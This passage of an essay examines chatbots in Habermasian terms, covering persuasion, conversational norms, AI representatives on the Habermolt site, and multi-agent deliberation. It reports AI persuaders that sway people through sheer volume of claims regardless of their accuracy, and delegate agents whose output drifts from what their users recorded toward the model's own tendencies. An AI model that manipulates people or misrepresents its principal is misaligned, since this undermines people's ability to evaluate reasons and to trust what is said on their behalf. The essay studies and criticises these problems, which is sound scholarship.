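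A defender of chatbots can reply that people can assess a reason no matter who gives it. Suppose the chatbot adds that the sister has asked for the hospital records, and that if she learns the truth from them she may doubt everything else Anna has told her. Anna can judge this as well as the mathematician could judge an anonymous note about her proof. Monti quotes Habermas's view that people can understand reasons only by taking them seriously and evaluating them, and concludes that readers treat a chatbot's text as if its author had reasons. But this view supports the defender at least as well, since Anna can evaluate the reason without deciding what its author is. *Do Language Models Communicate?* goes further and argues that communication doesn't require communicative intent at all.

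The reply succeeds for arguments that Anna can check. It doesn't cover "most people in your position are glad they told", because she would need to know where that claim came from. It also doesn't make the chatbot's agreement matter, because discourse is supposed to end in the agreement of the people affected, and a chatbot has nothing at stake in the farmers' rota. It can still give the farmers an objection they hadn't considered. Calling such systems "artificial discursive agents", as *From LLM to LDM* (Lakel, 2025) proposes, doesn't give them a stake in the outcome.

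Monti also worries that chatbots could cause value capture in their users, an idea he borrows from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Value capture happens when someone with rich or half-formed values lets an institution's explicit and usually simpler version take over her reasoning. A runner who starts out enjoying the woods, for example, may end up running to raise her step count. If a chatbot describes Anna's problem as one of "setting boundaries", and describes millions of other family quarrels that way, people may stop thinking about such quarrels in terms of loyalty. They also can't argue with whoever chose the vocabulary. Monti regards this as a risk of domination, meaning the power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's choices.

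This worry doesn't depend on whether chatbots are agents, since newspaper owners have had some of the same power. It is also still mostly a prediction. The studies he cites find that the values models express are erratic and vary with context, so models are less likely to push everyone in one direction by accident. A government or company could still do so deliberately.

### Different norms for different conversations

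Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask which norms should govern a chatbot's speech, regardless of what kind of thing a chatbot is. They start from Paul Grice's rules of conversation, such as being relevant and saying only what one has evidence for, and argue that what these rules require depends on the purpose of the conversation.

| Conversation | Purpose | Norms | A system that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
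| Scientific | To explain, predict or control things | Accuracy, consistency, keeping facts apart from opinions | Meta's Galactica, which produced false and racist text and lost its public demonstration after three days in 2022 |
| Democratic | To cooperate despite differences | Civility, honesty about one's views, readiness to justify them | Microsoft's Tay, which posted abuse on Twitter and lasted less than a day in 2016 |
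| Creative | To make something original | Freedom to break many of the other norms | AI Dungeon, a game that generated sexual stories involving children |

They mention Habermas's ideal speech situation as a stricter version of the democratic norms, and think designers can approximate its virtues. But Habermas's rules give rights to participants, whereas these norms restrict a product. The norms require a chatbot to be civil to its users without requiring users to tolerate its opinions.

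This is a sensible way to divide the problem, and better than testing every sentence for truth, but somebody has to decide which kind of conversation is taking place. Anna's question about her sister fits none of the three kinds. If Ben asks for "a story in which the upstream farms deserve the water" and sends it to his neighbours, he has brought a creative text into a political dispute. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect such mixtures, and want both theory and public participation to help settle which norms apply.

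### When persuasion becomes strategic action

Chatbots can also influence people by giving them reasons, or what look like reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

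| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Five to ten months later, however, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, there was also no detectable effect on a new donation.

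Habermas would call the persuaders' side of these conversations strategic, whether the persuader was a human or a machine. The debaters were trying to win a bonus and could presumably have argued the opposite if the researchers had asked. A barrister also argues for whoever pays her, but this does little harm in a courtroom, where everyone knows her role and an opponent answers her. The participants in the study heard no opponent and didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. The messages might be less persuasive if readers also learned from the label that the program had instructions to win them over and would argue the other side on request.

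The way the AI persuaded people is more troubling. It averaged 294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false. These people were free to question any claim, as the rules of discourse require, but nobody can question 37 claims in six or seven replies. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit changed several things at once, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims was responsible, but it does suggest limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies as a remedy.

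If a chatbot isn't an agent, the strategic action belongs to whoever instructs it. Suppose Ben sets one to persuade the downstream farmers, and he sincerely believes every reason it gives them. Communicative action also requires him to be willing to give way to a better argument, and he can't give way to one if he never reads the replies.

### Sending a representative

Habermas allowed advocates to speak for people who can't take part in discourse, such as babies. Habermolt, a public website that Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe, provides AI representatives for people who could take part but don't have the time. It works like this:

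1. An AI agent interviews the user and keeps a written memory of her views.
2. At intervals she chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions, joins those for which its memory seems sufficient, and writes an opinion on her behalf.
3. The agents can read all the opinions and propose group statements. Each agent ranks the proposals, and the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, picks a winner.
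4. The user can inspect and edit everything her agent has produced, or withdraw its opinion. The software then recalculates the result.

The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when the researchers examined it. Opinions that agents wrote unattended had an average similarity of 0.745, where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.649 for opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unattended opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. The model's own tendencies seem to have sometimes replaced what it had recorded about its user, though the comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and some of the similarity could reflect real agreement among users.

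Low and colleagues also found that Habermolt's procedure produced more representative statements than nine alternatives. But two other language models judged this from the users' profiles and opinions, so it doesn't show that the users would have recognized the statements as theirs. The same models rated the statements about 2 out of 5 for how readily anyone could act on them.

An earlier proposal by Jarrett and colleagues would count a representative as faithful if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached had the person taken part herself. Taken literally, this standard is too easy to meet in a large group. One participant among a thousand seldom changes the outcome, so an agent could misstate everything Ruth believes and still count as faithful.

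### How models deliberate with one another

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that digital representatives of this kind rest on a mistaken assumption about how models reason together. His evidence comes from 1,980 runs using eleven configurations of models from late 2025. In each run, five AI agents twice answered a survey on one of twelve topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. Each time, they rated a list of considerations and ranked some policies. In two thirds of the runs, the agents also discussed the topic for two rounds.

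He measures the result with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies. For each pair of participants, it compares how closely their ratings of the considerations match with how closely their policy rankings match:

index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

If Anna's and Ben's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.6 but their rankings of the policies correlate at only 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and their index is 0.2. If discussion raises the correlation between their rankings to 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.8. They could also score the maximum of 1 by disagreeing about the policies exactly as much as they disagree about the considerations. So the index is higher when people understand why they disagree, but it doesn't measure whether their reasons are good.

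| Measure | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion, out of 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Rise in the index | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Variety of views at the start | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in variety | Slight rise | Fall of 1.2 |

The AI groups argued as well and as respectfully as people, but gained much less. Their gain of 0.03 came only when the instructions spelled out how to deliberate, and its confidence interval just includes zero. The models did best on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and got worse on contested questions, such as begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

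Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with identical instructions, so their similar starting views are unsurprising. In a pilot of 60 runs, Flechtner gave the agents different outlooks, drawn from real participants' answers. The agents then started with more varied views than people do, but the index still didn't rise. They moved closer together only on the considerations, while people in human assemblies did so mainly on policies. These results are suggestive, but the pilot covered only three topics, and Flechtner didn't test models released since or agents that had interviewed a particular person, as Habermolt's do.

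He concludes that people can use models as tools, for instance to summarize, translate or suggest points someone has missed, but should not treat the output as positions that have already been reasoned through. He also suspects that anyone who argues with a chatbot about a contested question is treating it as more than a tool. That goes too far, because Anna might argue with it only to find the weak points in her own case.

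### What Ruth would need

Suppose Ruth, who thinks large families should get more water, is away when her agent joins the farmers' discussion. Its memory records that she cares about fairness, so it supports equal turns. She comes home to find that the rota has passed with her apparent support.

Before she can accept that result as her own, she has to be able to inspect what the agent wrote and what it relied on. She also needs to see the objections others raised. Otherwise she is deferring to reasons she hasn't examined, which is Lafont's objection to making citizens obey a minipublic.

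Ruth must then be able to correct it. When a Habermolt user corrects her agent, the software usually updates the agent's memory, but the opinions the agent has already given in other discussions don't change. If it has misdescribed Ruth in ten discussions, she has to find and fix all ten. Low and colleagues suggest asking users whether the agent got them wrong or they have changed their minds. The answer matters to the other farmers too. If the agent got Ruth wrong, she never supported the rota. If she has changed her mind, she may have a new argument that they should hear.

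Only 8 of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents submitted, or they may never have looked at it, but the software counts the opinions either way. It could instead count only the opinions that users have confirmed. Users would lose much of the time that delegation saves, but that seems reasonable when the result will bind people.

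Finally, Ruth must be able to withdraw before the decision takes effect. Habermolt can recalculate a statement at any time, but if the farmers have already replaced the gates to suit the rota, removing her name changes very little. So she needs notice of what her agent has done and enough time to respond. The others may still outvote her, and she may have to follow the rota for now, but they can't claim she agreed to it.
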